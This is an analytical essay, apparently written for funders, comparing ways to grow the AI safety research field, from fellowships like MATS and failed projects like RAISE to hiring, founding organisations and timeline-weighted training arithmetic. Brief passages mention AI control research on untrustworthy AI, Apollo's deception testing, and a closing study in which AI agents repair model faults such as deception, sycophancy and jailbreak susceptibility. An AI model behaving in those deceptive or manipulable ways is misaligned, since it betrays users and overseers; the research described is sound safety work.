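If mentors are scarce, it would help to replace as much of their teaching as possible with good written material. Alfrink (*Announcing AASAA*, 2017) tried to do this with a project called Accelerating AI Safety Adoption in Academia, when the field had, by his count, about 50 researchers. He later renamed the project RAISE, the Road to AI Safety Excellence.

Alfrink had met many intelligent people who wanted to switch to safety research and couldn't. They had to learn each concept from the paper that introduced it, which often explained it poorly. Usually nobody was available to answer their questions, and they had no assurance of a job at the end. He wanted a tested route into the field, with clear signs of progress, other people to learn with, and much better explanations. He planned to start with a free online course, then use it to persuade universities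 to teach the subject. He assumed that many students would choose it if they encountered it early enough, but said this needed checking.

One reader agreed that poor explanations were a huge problem but doubted that specialist explainers would solve it. The best explanations they knew came from researchers who explained things part-time. They compared students to torches and wrote that "you can only light a torch from another torch". Mathematicians had taught some of the mathematics at the reader's secondary school, and the reader felt this had set them up for life. They suggested that perhaps MIRI should make its researchers spend half their time writing explanations.

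Someone else pointed out that universities follow much the same policy and so end up with teachers who hate teaching. Another reader thought some of the complexity of research was essential and some accidental. Good explanation can remove the accidental part, but the best researchers aren't usually the best at explaining research. A clear writer can spare students weeks of confusion over a known result, but only someone who has done research can describe what it is like to choose the next experiment.

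RAISE lasted about two years. Alfrink's *RAISE post-mortem* (2019) recounts that more than 80 people volunteered to write material, but most did not turn up consistently, so he began to pay people. For the first year, the money covered roughly one person on a low wage and was never secured more than two months ahead. He spent nearly all his time on administration and had little left to review the lessons. The team then moved to cheap shared housing in England, grew to about four people and soon produced a first version of the course. A major research organisation then declined to continue its experimental funding, and the Long-Term Future Fund turned down an application. They liked the aim but didn't think the course was developing well, and Alfrink closed the project in June 2019.

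RAISE had problems besides money. Leong (2019), in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?*, understood that the course had also failed to produce a significant improvement when the team tested it, though Alfrink doesn't mention this. Oliver Habryka replied that the team had no experience of alignment research and lacked the technical background it was trying to teach, so it would tend to teach the obvious things instead of the useful ones.

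In 2021 Alfrink added a note to his account saying that a new course in Cambridge, AGI Safety Fundamentals, looked likely to succeed. He was perplexed that the main difference from his own project was simply that its organisers used existing readings instead of writing their own. That course grew into BlueDot Impact. The course's organisers had more good material to choose from than Alfrink did in 2017, so his original plan was less foolish than he made it sound. But a funder considering a new curriculum today should first check which parts of it already exist.

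### What a syllabus leaves out

Another contributor to *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?* distinguished mathematical knowledge, such as being able to state Pythagoras's theorem, from mathematical thinking, such as being able to prove it from first principles. The contributor considered the thinking extremely useful for safety research and most of the knowledge not very useful, and noted that mathematics courses already existed.

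MATS makes a similar distinction. Rocket and colleagues wanted fellows to gain depth in one specialism, breadth across the field, and research taste, including knowing which assumptions to test and when to abandon a line of research. A syllabus can cover most of the depth and breadth, because somebody already knows the answers and can write them down, but taste is much harder to teach this way.

Suppose a fellow wants to find out whether a language model can detect when someone is testing it. A course can teach her to train a probe, a simple program that finds patterns in the model's internal activity. Her probe distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations 95% of the time. Her mentor asks whether the test prompts are longer than the others. They are, so the probe may only be detecting length. The mentor might also say the question is worth two more weeks of work but not two more months.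 A textbook can warn about confounding factors in general, but the fellow has to spot this one in her own data, and she learns to do so faster if someone catches the first few for her.

Fellows' own estimates fit this picture loosely. On a ten-point scale, the 2023–24 cohort thought it had improved by 1.9 points in breadth, 1.5 in technical depth and 1.4 in taste. The gaps are small, and fellows can more easily notice that they have heard of more research agendas than that their judgement has improved.

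*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, written in 2023 when MATS still used its older name, argued that short fellowships can't rely on apprenticeship to teach good scientific method. Universities expect students to absorb it from their supervisors. The letter described this as a poor way to teach even over several years, since it depends on how good the supervisor's own method is, and a worse one over several months. It therefore argued that MATS should teach the philosophy and strategy of research directly, in seminars. MATS replied that it already ran workshops on breaking down problems and choosing a strategy, and offered individual help.

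The figures for contact hours support the letter's argument, but fellows' opinions of the teaching do not. In winter 2023–24 MATS replaced an online course with seven weekly discussions of strategy, on topics such as how hard alignment is and which research deserves priority. The median fellow attended four, and 57% would have preferred fewer. Fellows rated seminars and workshops as a small part of the programme's value and mentorship as a significant part. They may have been wrong about what they needed, because people with ten weeks to produce a result tend to resent other demands on their time.

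Fellowships can also neglect things that would be easy to put in a syllabus. People in the 2024 extension had few problems with basic programming, but many worked out by trial and error how to store experimental results or manage a shared software environment. Some told MATS that they would have liked guides or pair programming, and a few good tutorials would fix this problem. At least 60% of the 16 survey respondents worried about their technical readiness for jobs, and no fellowship of this length can provide the three to five years of engineering experience that some employers asked for.

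Mentors can teach some things to a group. Thirty people could watch Nanda hesitate, change his mind and drop an idea as he does research, which a finished paper rarely shows, but he wouldn't have time to look at everyone's data. A programme might therefore use written material for known results, demonstrations for the habits of a good researcher, and the mentor's limited time for comments on each fellow's project.

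### Getting past the same few bad ideas

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher who has mentored for MATS, believes that training can speed up even the development of judgement. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), he responded to people who wanted to fund almost anyone willing to try alignment research, much as venture capitalists back many companies in the hope that one or two succeed spectacularly. This works only if newcomers pursue different ideas, and Wentworth had found that they didn't. He guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI.

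He had the impression, from what he called very limited data, that most newcomers need about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful. He had started with a bad idea himself. He thought people could move much faster by looking for flaws in their own plans. In one exercise, a person proposes a plan, someone else describes a way it could fail, and the first person has to repair the plan or find another. Having a second and third idea in reserve helps, because people give up a plan more easily when it isn't their only one.

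In summer 2022 Wentworth tried this on about a dozen MATS fellows. They worked in teams that argued over each other's ideas, and he encouraged them to change projects often. They spent two days learning to predict what Wentworth would say about a plan, and a third day doing the same with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. By the end, he thought the median fellow's ideas were about as good as those of someone three years further along, which would mean the summer had cut the five years to about two.

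That would be an extraordinary return, but the evidence for it is Wentworth's opinion of his own students, which he described as tentative and subjective. He also judged their ideas by the standards he had taught them that summer, so some of the apparent progress may have been agreement with him. In a fairer test, researchers who disagree with Wentworth would grade proposals from his students and from comparable newcomers, without knowing which were which.

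Several people worried about this kind of agreement. Radford Neal, a statistician, pointed out that a mentor's reason for rejecting an idea may be wrong. A newcomer who reads the reason in a paper can question it and keep pursuing the idea, but one who hears it from a respected mentor is more likely to give up. Another commenter, GeneSmith, expected the most talented newcomers to compete for places on any fast track, leaving fewer people outside it to notice such mistakes. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, suspected that too many people had already trained themselves to think like a crude version of Yudkowsky, and that this had harmed research.

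Wentworth replied that he gave his fellows very little feedback on the substance of their ideas, because he didn't want them to defer to him, and that he preferred people to do the exercises with their peers. He had presented the prediction exercise as building a separate "John model" so that fellows would keep his views apart from their own. This seemed to work with at least one fellow, who would hear his objection, say that the John model had predicted it, and go on disagreeing. Wentworth's reply is a good answer to Neal's worry about deference, but a weaker answer to Kulveit's, since someone can reject Wentworth's conclusions and still divide up the problem as he does.

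Events since 2022 make the objection harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, another MATS mentor, said at the time that training AI to help with alignment was a set of whole research topics that newcomers mistook for solutions, rather than a bad idea. Those topics have since become central to the field. The largest track at MATS now includes interpretability and scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise systems they couldn't check on their own. Wentworth may still be right that such work won't solve the hardest part of the problem. But a school founded in 2022 on his list of bad ideas would have steered its students away from much of the work that employers now hire people to do.

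One protection is to use many mentors who disagree. MATS tries to choose mentors with varied research agendas, in case some agendas turn out to be useless, and worries that a programme of its size could skew the whole field's research. Even so, interpretability accounted for 52% of the presentations in winter 2023–24, and MATS planned to reduce its share. When mentors choose both the fellows and most of the projects, a cohort's interests will resemble its mentors'.

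Conjecture, a London AI safety company, tried to avoid the problem by not assigning mentors. Its 2022 programme, Refine, aimed to find people with unusual minds and help them create research agendas radically different from the existing ones. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports that none of the five participants had done so. Two were pursuing their own ideas, which stayed fairly close to established approaches, one was still developing an idea, one had turned to field-building, and one wanted to learn more first. All five said they would highly recommend the programme.

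Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, partly blamed its recruitment. He had advertised on the usual websites and chat groups, so he attracted the usual people and had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He also wished he had started with a tour of existing research and exercises in finding holes in it, much as Wentworth did. Five people are too few to show that the approach can't work, and radically new agendas are rare under any conditions. Conjecture did not plan another cohort, partly because Shimi thought MATS was doing well and partly because he considered his own research more valuable.

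AFFINE, a month-long seminar for 30 people in 2026, made a similar attempt. Its organisers argue that most programmes demand results within months, which pushes newcomers to adopt an existing way of seeing the problem before they have questioned it. They also think that working under a single mentor discourages independence. Mentors gave talks and advice, but participants did most of the teaching, using an app to list topics they were willing to explain. The organisers asked for no output, but at first the participants didn't believe them and tried to work out what they secretly wanted.

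Participants rated AFFINE, Refine and MATS highly, so a funder can't use ratings to tell which design works best. AFFINE required no output, so it will take years to find out whether its alumni think more originally than other newcomers. A funder who wants more people to carry out existing research agendas can choose among several well-tried designs. Programmes meant to help people invent new agendas are still experimental, and a funder considering one should ask the organisers beforehand how they will judge the result.

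## Ways to build the field without training newcomers

Besides running courses and fellowships, a funder that wants more safety research can hire established scientists, persuade experienced people to change fields, back founders, enlarge a good research group, pay universities to take up the subject, or tell more people about the risk. It can also hand some of the work to AI systems, where the main question is when to do so. Most of these routes still require somebody to learn the field, and differ from a fellowship mainly in how much that person already knows and who pays while they learn.

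### Hiring outstanding people

The most extravagant hiring plan came from Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*. He suggested paying $5 million for a year's work on alignment to winners of the Fields Medal, a top mathematics prize, or to anyone else leading alignment researchers would want on a dream team. Contracts could be as short as three months, and the sums could go as high as $1 billion. Fellows would be paid for their time, regardless of results. He imagined offering the mathematician Terence Tao $10 million, with another $5 million to keep his university happy.

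Some of these people might well come. Huawei has recruited four Fields medallists, though all of them went on working close to their earlier research. Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, is a better precedent. He had written that it would take an irresistible technical problem to get him to work on alignment. Readers of his blog then asked what would persuade him, which led to an offer from Jan Leike of OpenAI, and he accepted. Aaronson had known about the subject for years, so he wasn't a typical outsider. Still, a serious invitation, which costs little, may have mattered more than an enormous sum.

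Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the plan would fail even if the geniuses accepted. People with obvious achievements tend to come from fields where they can quickly check whether a result is right, and they may do much worse without that feedback. They wouldn't know where the real difficulties were, and the funder couldn't tell good work from bad unless Yudkowsky checked all of it himself. He said he didn't have the stamina for that.

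Colbourn answered that somebody should at least run the experiment, and that a panel of alignment researchers could choose the fellows. Someone would still have to judge the fellows' work afterwards. His plan also offered them guidance from top alignment researchers. The median MATS fellow reported two hours of contact time a week, and at that rate a year's fellowship would take about 100 hours of a senior researcher's time. High pay wouldn't overcome the shortage of supervisors unless the stars soon needed less help than other newcomers.

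Colbourn approached people and organisations that might have run the scheme, but none took it on. By the time he published it in March 2023, he thought it was too late for the scheme to be the best plan and that a global moratorium on advanced AI should come first. He also saw a significant risk that the geniuses would make AI more powerful instead of safer.

Critics complained that MIRI expected would-be researchers to publish alignment work online or get into one of its workshops before it would consider hiring them. One compared this to Microsoft telling a 32-year-old software engineer who applies for a job that he must first do a six-month unpaid internship, with no promise of being hired. Normal employers hire clever people and then train them, accepting that some will leave before they become useful.

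MIRI's defenders replied that Microsoft knows how to teach people its own software, however odd, whereas nobody had a reliable way to teach alignment. They added that universities make people spend years qualifying at their own expense. The critics reasonably answered that a doctorate in computer science qualifies someone for many employers, while a record of posts about alignment might qualify them for only one. Another critic wanted MIRI to recruit people of John von Neumann's calibre, as Los Alamos had done. But Los Alamos could recruit the leading figures of a thriving field and give them a concrete engineering problem.

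The critics were right that an engineer with a family can't work unpaid for six months for a chance at a single job, though talented people still need to learn, as the defenders said. An employer that hires ten clever outsiders, teaches them for six months and keeps four has in effect run a training programme and paid its trainees full salaries.

### Moving experienced people across

There are far more experienced people in neighbouring fields than there are geniuses. Residencies like those at Anthropic and MATS pay some of them to switch to AI safety, and a funder can do the same with individual grants. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a non-profit known for its work on AI control, said he wanted to attract computer security specialists, because he sees keeping an untrustworthy AI in check as naturally a security problem. He also wanted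 more economists and political scientists.

Shlegeris complained that people in mid-career often underestimate how much they have to learn. A lawyer, for example, looks for purely legal work on AI and ends up doing something only shallowly connected to AI itself. He wanted such people to spend months studying the subject first. Greenblatt had found that they aren't very "plastic", though he allowed that he and Shlegeris might have met an unrepresentative sample. A grant to an experienced person should probably cover several months of study before the funder expects any output.

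Experienced people also give up more than graduates do by switching to AI safety. One sceptic asked why somebody with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should drop it for AI safety. Another person replied that two doctors with strong backgrounds in public health now do exceptional work on AI risk. Their example shows that the move is possible, but not how many others made it and achieved little.

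A more ambitious idea is to persuade capabilities researchers, who make AI more powerful, to switch to safety work. Each one who switched would speed up safety work and slow down the work that creates the danger. One proposal was to talk to them individually until most had switched. A critic noted that more than 10,000 people attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2019, and estimated that talking to everyone relevant would take at least hundreds of thousands of hours. Some prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments without changing their minds. A supporter of the proposal replied that fewer than 1,000 people drive general progress in AI, so the list could be much shorter.

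The critic also suggested that nearly all the benefit would come from the gain to safety research, not from slowing capabilities research. If progress depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers, every doubling adds the same amount. Moving 100 people from a capabilities workforce of 10,000 to a safety workforce of 600 would then add ln(700/600), or 0.154, to safety and take ln(10,000/9,900), or 0.010, from capabilities, about a fifteenth as much. If only 1,000 capabilities researchers matter and all 100 converts are among them, the loss to capabilities rises to ln(1,000/900), or 0.105. That slowdown would be worth having, but those 1,000 people probably have the best-paid and most enjoyable jobs in the industry, so they would be the hardest to persuade.

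### Founding organisations

A new organisation gives researchers somewhere to work and may take up a problem others have neglected. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025) argued that the field gives founders too little status and support. He declared an obvious conflict of interest as a co-director of MATS and described the piece as mostly hot takes.

His main argument was that the field was growing too slowly. Applications from mentors at MATS were rising by 50% a year, and applications from fellows faster still, but the number of working researchers was rising by only 25%. At that rate the field would be about six times as large after eight years. Kidd wanted it to be 10 to 100 times as large in that time, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year. He didn't think existing organisations could achieve this by hiring incrementally.

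Kidd gave several reasons why founders are scarce. People who worry about catastrophe tend to be cautious and theoretical, which founders usually aren't. Research jobs bring more prestige and often more pay. Grantmakers have sometimes deliberately held back young organisations, and an influential 2022 memo warned that a mass movement would dilute the field's quality. Meanwhile, the leading AI companies were doubling or tripling in size every year.

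Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, agreed that more people should found organisations but thought these arguments were weak. He said that anyone who only wants the field to be bigger can join Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can hire a great many people, though he thought the consequences of joining would often be quite bad. His claim about how many people they can hire is doubtful, because some large organisations told MATS they couldn't get approval to hire.

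His better objection was that a safety organisation with a useless strategy can carry on for as long as its funders like it, whereas a start-up that makes something useless loses its customers. The founder of a safety organisation therefore needs an independent understanding of the problem. Habryka wanted founders to develop and demonstrate that understanding by writing in public or by working for a long time under someone who had done so. Otherwise, he expected young founders to end up selling AI companies environments for training their models. Kidd knew of only two such companies with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka answered that the trade had only just become profitable and offered to bet that there would be many more within a year or two.

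They also disagreed about whether a growing field can protect its standards. Kidd thought later-stage programmes and grantmakers could turn weak applicants away. Habryka expected rejected applicants to learn to imitate whatever evaluators look for, or to press for lower standards, as he thought had happened at elite universities. Kidd said he had felt little such pressure at MATS, but conceded that it might come with time.

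Another commenter thought people overestimate founders' multiplier effects. If a founder recruits ten people and eight of them drift towards something easier and useless, she has added only two researchers to the problem she had in mind. Someone else argued that a start-up's value comes from doing something new, because a person who wants to do standard interpretability work or test models for dangerous capabilities can join an organisation that already does it.

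Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, began with a gap of this kind. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had been preparing for safety work by doing a master's degree and a doctorate in machine learning. He paused the doctorate and joined MATS in early 2023, where he concluded that deception was the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for it. So a training programme helped to produce a founder whose organisation created jobs for other researchers. Kidd also took part in MATS, in its pilot, then sent an organiser a document on how to improve the programme and was soon helping to run it.

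A funder can also make it less frightening to found an organisation. One suggestion was to insure people who leave good jobs to build the field, by promising them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they fail and can't find other decent work. Someone who found a new job after four months would cost the funder $8,000 to $20,000.

### Growing one group: Redwood and MATS

Redwood tried to expand by hiring. It had about six staff when it began its first big project in mid-2021, and it planned to double its technical staff every six months. That would have meant 24 people by mid-2022 and 96 a year later. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say it reached about 20, many of them interns or part-timers, and then shrank. The first project, an attempt to stop a language model from writing about injuries, had little influence. Staff left as Redwood lost faith in that work and then in interpretability.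 By late 2023 it had four full-time employees, and for a time only Shlegeris and Greenblatt remained.

Redwood did its most influential work while it was small. Two or three people at a time produced its first paper on AI control in about four months. A follow-up took 16 or 17 months, with researchers joining and leaving during the project. The follow-up was also technically harder, so team size may not fully explain the difference. But Shlegeris concluded that a group should work out what it wants to do, and what it is good at, before hiring many people. Redwood had grown back to 12 full-time staff by the time of the recording.

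Shlegeris has described Redwood, his own organisation, and MATS as two approaches to getting more technical safety research done. Redwood builds a strong group around its own ideas, while MATS places newcomers with many established researchers. He found it very unclear which had done better, but said MATS looked "at the very least competitive". He also said that anyone who had followed a rule against working on MATS in its early days would have been badly wrong. He had little reason to overpraise an alternative to Redwood, although he was speaking to one of MATS's funders and Redwood supervises MATS fellows.

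The two approaches have also helped each other. In late 2021 Redwood ran a three-week machine-learning bootcamp for about 40 people, and Greenblatt first came to Redwood to write material for it and help teach. Redwood's ideas about control later gave MATS fellows a research agenda. A funder supporting a small group that has found a promising question should probably let it hire slowly. Funding rapid growth is much riskier when the group is still looking for a promising question.

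### Building an academic field

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) investigated how philanthropists helped earlier fields grow. His cases were bioethics, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, animal advocacy, and American geriatrics and environmentalism. He concluded that people have tried most of the obvious methods and that these often work. For an academic subject, these include workshops, conferences, professorships, research centres and calls for proposals.

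They also include fellowships and courses, so his history gives a funder no reason to prefer universities to training. It is better evidence that people can grow a field deliberately. Even that conclusion calls for some caution, because he studied some cases much less thoroughly than others, and historians are unlikely to write about fields that never got started.

Muehlhauser studied cryonics and molecular nanotechnology as examples of failed field-building. Both became known through popular books before their advocates had won over scientists in neighbouring subjects. In 1982 the Society for Cryobiology denied membership to people who freeze the dead. The chemist Richard Smalley later argued publicly that the molecular machines imagined by Eric Drexler, nanotechnology's best-known advocate, couldn't work.

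AI safety ran some of the same risk. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, avoiding academia's baggage but perhaps losing some of its strengths. Shlegeris recalls that when Redwood started in 2021, even graduate students who worried about an AI takeover usually had supervisors who didn't. A professorship for someone who takes the problem seriously would change that for every student they supervise. But if a university takes a year to fill the post and a doctorate takes four, the first student would graduate only after five years.

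Funding can also lead people to relabel their research without changing it. Habryka is reluctant to name the approaches he thinks deserve investment, because he has seen people redefine such terms to attract recruits or funding. A call for proposals on "AI safety" would encourage this. A call that describes a particular problem and has reviewers who understand it is harder to exploit, but it needs the same senior people whom fellowships want as mentors.

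### Informing people about the risk

Habryka believes that people in AI safety have very little of their impact through their research. He thinks most of it comes from helping others understand what is happening with AI, what is at stake and what might reduce the danger. He also sees promise in tools that help companies, politicians or countries coordinate. If he is right, a funder should often prefer a good writer or policy adviser to another researcher.

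Nobody has measured this, and the two kinds of work are hard to separate. Habryka grants that safety researchers have produced evidence of how difficult alignment is, which writers and advisers can then explain. One person replied that newcomers who can't contribute to research also struggle to find mentors and collaborators, so they get fewer chances to do other work in the field.

Informing people can also produce researchers. In 2023 Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team asked people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. University groups appeared in 25% of the answers, 80,000 Hours in 20% and effective altruism conferences in 12%. The foundation was funding these activities and chose whom to ask, so the figures may not hold for people it doesn't know. But they do suggest that many careers in the field begin with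 a conversation or advice, well before any research training.

The delay can be long. Someone handed Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk, in his first week at university in 2015, eight years before he started Apollo. In the same team's experience, written and filmed material usually has to be exceptionally good to change careers, though events can do so without being exceptional.

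Public warnings can also have unwanted effects. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses a violent attack motivated by writing about AI doom, the same writing that inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. It suggests that the violence may have been foreseeable, because a technical community raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear into political action. Funders of public communication should therefore ask what people will be able to do once they are worried.

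The speeds below are rough estimates of the time from the first spending to useful research.

| Route | Scarce input used | Speed | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire established scientists | Experts who can guide them and judge their work | Some months to over a year | They solve the wrong problem and nobody notices |
| Move experienced people across | Several months of their time, and some supervision | Six months to a year | They keep doing their old work under a new name |
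| Found organisations | Founders who understand the problem | One to two years | The organisation survives without doing anything useful |
| Grow one research group | Good questions and senior staff | Months with a clear agenda, years without | It hires before it knows what to do |
| Build an academic field | Professors and expert reviewers | Five years or more | Academics relabel existing research |
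| Inform people | Excellent communicators | Days to reach people, often years to produce research | Alarm spreads without leading to useful action |

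## Compare the time training takes with the time left

A newcomer who needs five years of training can't help if the work is over in four. It could end in two ways. Advanced AI might arrive and settle the question of safety, well or badly, which would make further research moot. Or AI systems might become good enough to do the research themselves. The earlier of these dates fixes the time left, and a trainee's useful years are whatever remains of it after the lead time:

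useful years = time left − lead time, and never less than zero

Nobody knows how much time is left, so a funder has to work this out for each date it thinks possible and then average the answers, weighting each by the probability of its date.

### Three arrival dates and three kinds of training

Suppose the time left is 2, 9 or 24 years, each equally likely. A fellowship has a lead time of about a year, counting the application, the main programme and an extension. A doctorate takes five years, and a school that admits children at ten takes 13 years.

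| Route | Lead time | Useful years if 2 are left | If 9 are left | If 24 are left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 1 year | 1 | 8 | 23 | 10.7 |
| Doctorate | 5 years | 0 | 4 | 19 | 7.7 |
| School from age ten | 13 years | 0 | 0 | 11 | 3.7 |

In the two-year case only the fellowship yields anything, and it yields a single year.

A funder has to work out how many years a pupil would have left after training in each case, and then average those figures. By this method, the school is worth 3.7 years per pupil, all of it from the one case in three where AI comes late. A funder who subtracted the school's 13 years from the mean time left of 11.7 years, or who planned only for the middle case of nine years, would wrongly conclude that the school was useless.

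Counting only years of work, the fellowship comes first whatever the probabilities, because fellows start work soonest. A slower route can do better only if its graduates achieve more per year. With equal weights, a year of a doctoral graduate's work would have to be worth 1.4 times a year of a former fellow's to match the fellowship, and a year of a school graduate's work 2.9 times. The table below uses illustrative figures of 1.5 and 3 to convert every route into years of a former fellow's work.

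| Chance of 2, 9 and 24 years | Fellowship | Doctorate | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 5.3 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| One third each | 10.7 | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 16.3 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

The ranking reverses completely between the top row and the bottom one. But the multipliers do much of the work here. 

Both figures are invented, and the school's is hard to believe. A former fellow keeps learning at work and has 12 years' experience by the time the first pupil finishes school.

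Lead times also include the wait for a job. A fellow who spends two years applying has a lead time of three years and averages 9.0 useful years instead of 10.7. Careers also end, and if everyone leaves the field after ten years, all three routes yield ten useful years in the late case and the averages fall to 6.3, 4.7 and 3.3. The school then yields about half as many useful years as the fellowship, up from a third.

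A doctoral student who works on safety from the start might also produce something useful as early as the second year, which would raise the doctorate's average from 7.7 to 9.7 years, close to the fellowship's. The higher average doesn't apply to a student who spends the early years on another subject.

### Two dates, 22 years apart

The early and late cases roughly match two dates that people in the field took seriously in 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) restated the company's aim of creating an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI wants this system to advance both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Fortune (2026) says it could set its own research questions.

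Someone who joins MATS on 19 January 2027 and takes a year to become useful would have about two months of useful work before March 2028. But that date is only OpenAI's target for its own product. The best reason to take it seriously is that OpenAI, by its own measurements, met its earlier goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

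The later date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). In April and May the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, exists. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

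The two dates are for different milestones. AI could take over most safety research before it met the institute's definition of AGI, because it might still be worse than a good professional at other work, such as negotiating a merger. For a funder of training, 2050 is therefore probably too late. March 2028 may be too early, even if OpenAI succeeds, because its automated researcher would still need people to supervise it.

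One of the panel's short-range forecasts also looks too slow. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. That length was 1.5 hours when the institute's survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The panel may still be right about 2050, but this result gives a funder some reason to make its own dates earlier.

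### Slow training as insurance

The experts' answers give the best argument for funding slow routes anyway. Assuming AGI comes before 2100, they give a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065. Given the 80% chance that it comes before 2100 at all, the chance that it arrives by 2039 is roughly one in five. A school that admitted ten-year-olds in 2027 would graduate them in 2040, so they would have about a four in five chance of finishing before AGI arrived. If AGI does come late, people in the field might regret having spent two decades running only three-month fellowships. On this view, a few slow programmes are insurance, and the funder should expect them to be wasted if AGI comes early.

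Funding a school as insurance against AI arriving late makes sense if the school would then be more useful than a fellowship. But if AI is 24 years away, the fellowship yields 23 useful years and the school 11, so on years alone the fellowship is better. The school's supporters need to name something that the field would lack in that case and that fellowships can't supply. Professors and experienced supervisors are the obvious candidates, but a doctorate is a cheaper way to produce them than a school.

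A funder can also wait ten years and pay for doctorates only if AI still hasn't arrived. In the example, that happens only in the 24-year case. The students then finish in year 15 and have nine useful years each, compared with an average of 7.7 for students funded today. The funder keeps its money in the other two cases. But in the 24-year case, waiting loses ten of the 19 useful years each student would have had if funded at once.

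A school begun in year ten would finish in year 23 and leave one useful year, so a funder who wants a school has to start before knowing whether it will be needed. This is the only point on which the insurance argument is stronger for the school than for the doctorate, and the insurance still has to be worth the threefold difference in quality.

### How quickly programmes and people get going

In 2022 some supporters of alignment training argued that even a funder with decades left should start immediately, because a programme takes years to set up, improve and grow. BlueDot's course, for example, took years to reach thousands of people.

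Delaying a programme reduces the useful work from every cohort, not just the first few. For example, a new fellowship might take a year to set up, then admit 10 people in its first year, 20 in its second and 40 a year after that. Each fellow needs a year to become useful. If nine years are left, the programme produces 790 useful years of work. If the funder waits two years before starting, it produces 370, less than half as many.

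However, Bergal, the Coefficient Giving grantmaker, said in 2026 that she had seen many people, including some university students, go from first getting involved to doing useful work in less than a year. She therefore thought most field-building still looked very good even if AI comes very soon, though she had some doubt about work aimed at secondary-school students.

The two claims are compatible because one is about institutions and the other is about individuals. Together they favour adding places to existing programmes. An existing fellowship can use this year's money to train someone who is a useful researcher next year, while a new one has to be set up first and, in the two-year case, produces no researchers.

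Bergal was describing people she had noticed, and a grantmaker is more likely to notice those who succeed. Many of them had also done most of their learning beforehand. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, had three weeks to learn the material before he helped teach Redwood's bootcamp, which led to an internship there, but he had already learned practical machine learning at university. A one-year lead time is realistic for someone who can already program and train a model, but much too short for a beginner.

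### Whether newcomers can keep up with AI

Even if a trainee is ready in a year, AI may improve more in that time. In 2026 one commentator on field-building guessed that about half of the people who seriously took up AI safety in the following year would permanently lag behind the best AI systems in research ability. They would be below "intelligence escape velocity", meaning that AI would improve faster than they learned. The commentator expected AI to outdo top human experts around 2028, and would already spend less on the earliest stages of recruitment and training.

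One reply was that the argument matters little if, as Habryka believes, most people in the field have their impact outside research. The commentator agreed that it applies much less to policy and communications. A second reply was that field-building attracts very able people who use AI to improve themselves, and that nobody needs five years of research experience to contribute. The commentator accepted this too, but expected that researchers would soon spend their time managing AI agents, and that an AI agent could do this as well as a person who knew little about AI safety.

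The most direct test so far comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of AI agents ten known faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training). For each fault, agents first surveyed the literature, then five of them worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and shared the result with the others.

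Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result it closed. A model that starts at 40% on a test and reaches 70% has closed half the gap. They combined the scores from several tests with a geometric mean, so an agent that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. The best methods worked on all ten faults, on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

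For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This should worry anyone planning to train beginners, who would need more than two years to gain as much experience as these people had. Thirty runs that started from a human idea also did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, which is relevant to mentoring.

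The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had one attempt and could not see results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the average human proposal closed 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. All the agents had also read the same human-written literature, whether or not they started from a human idea.

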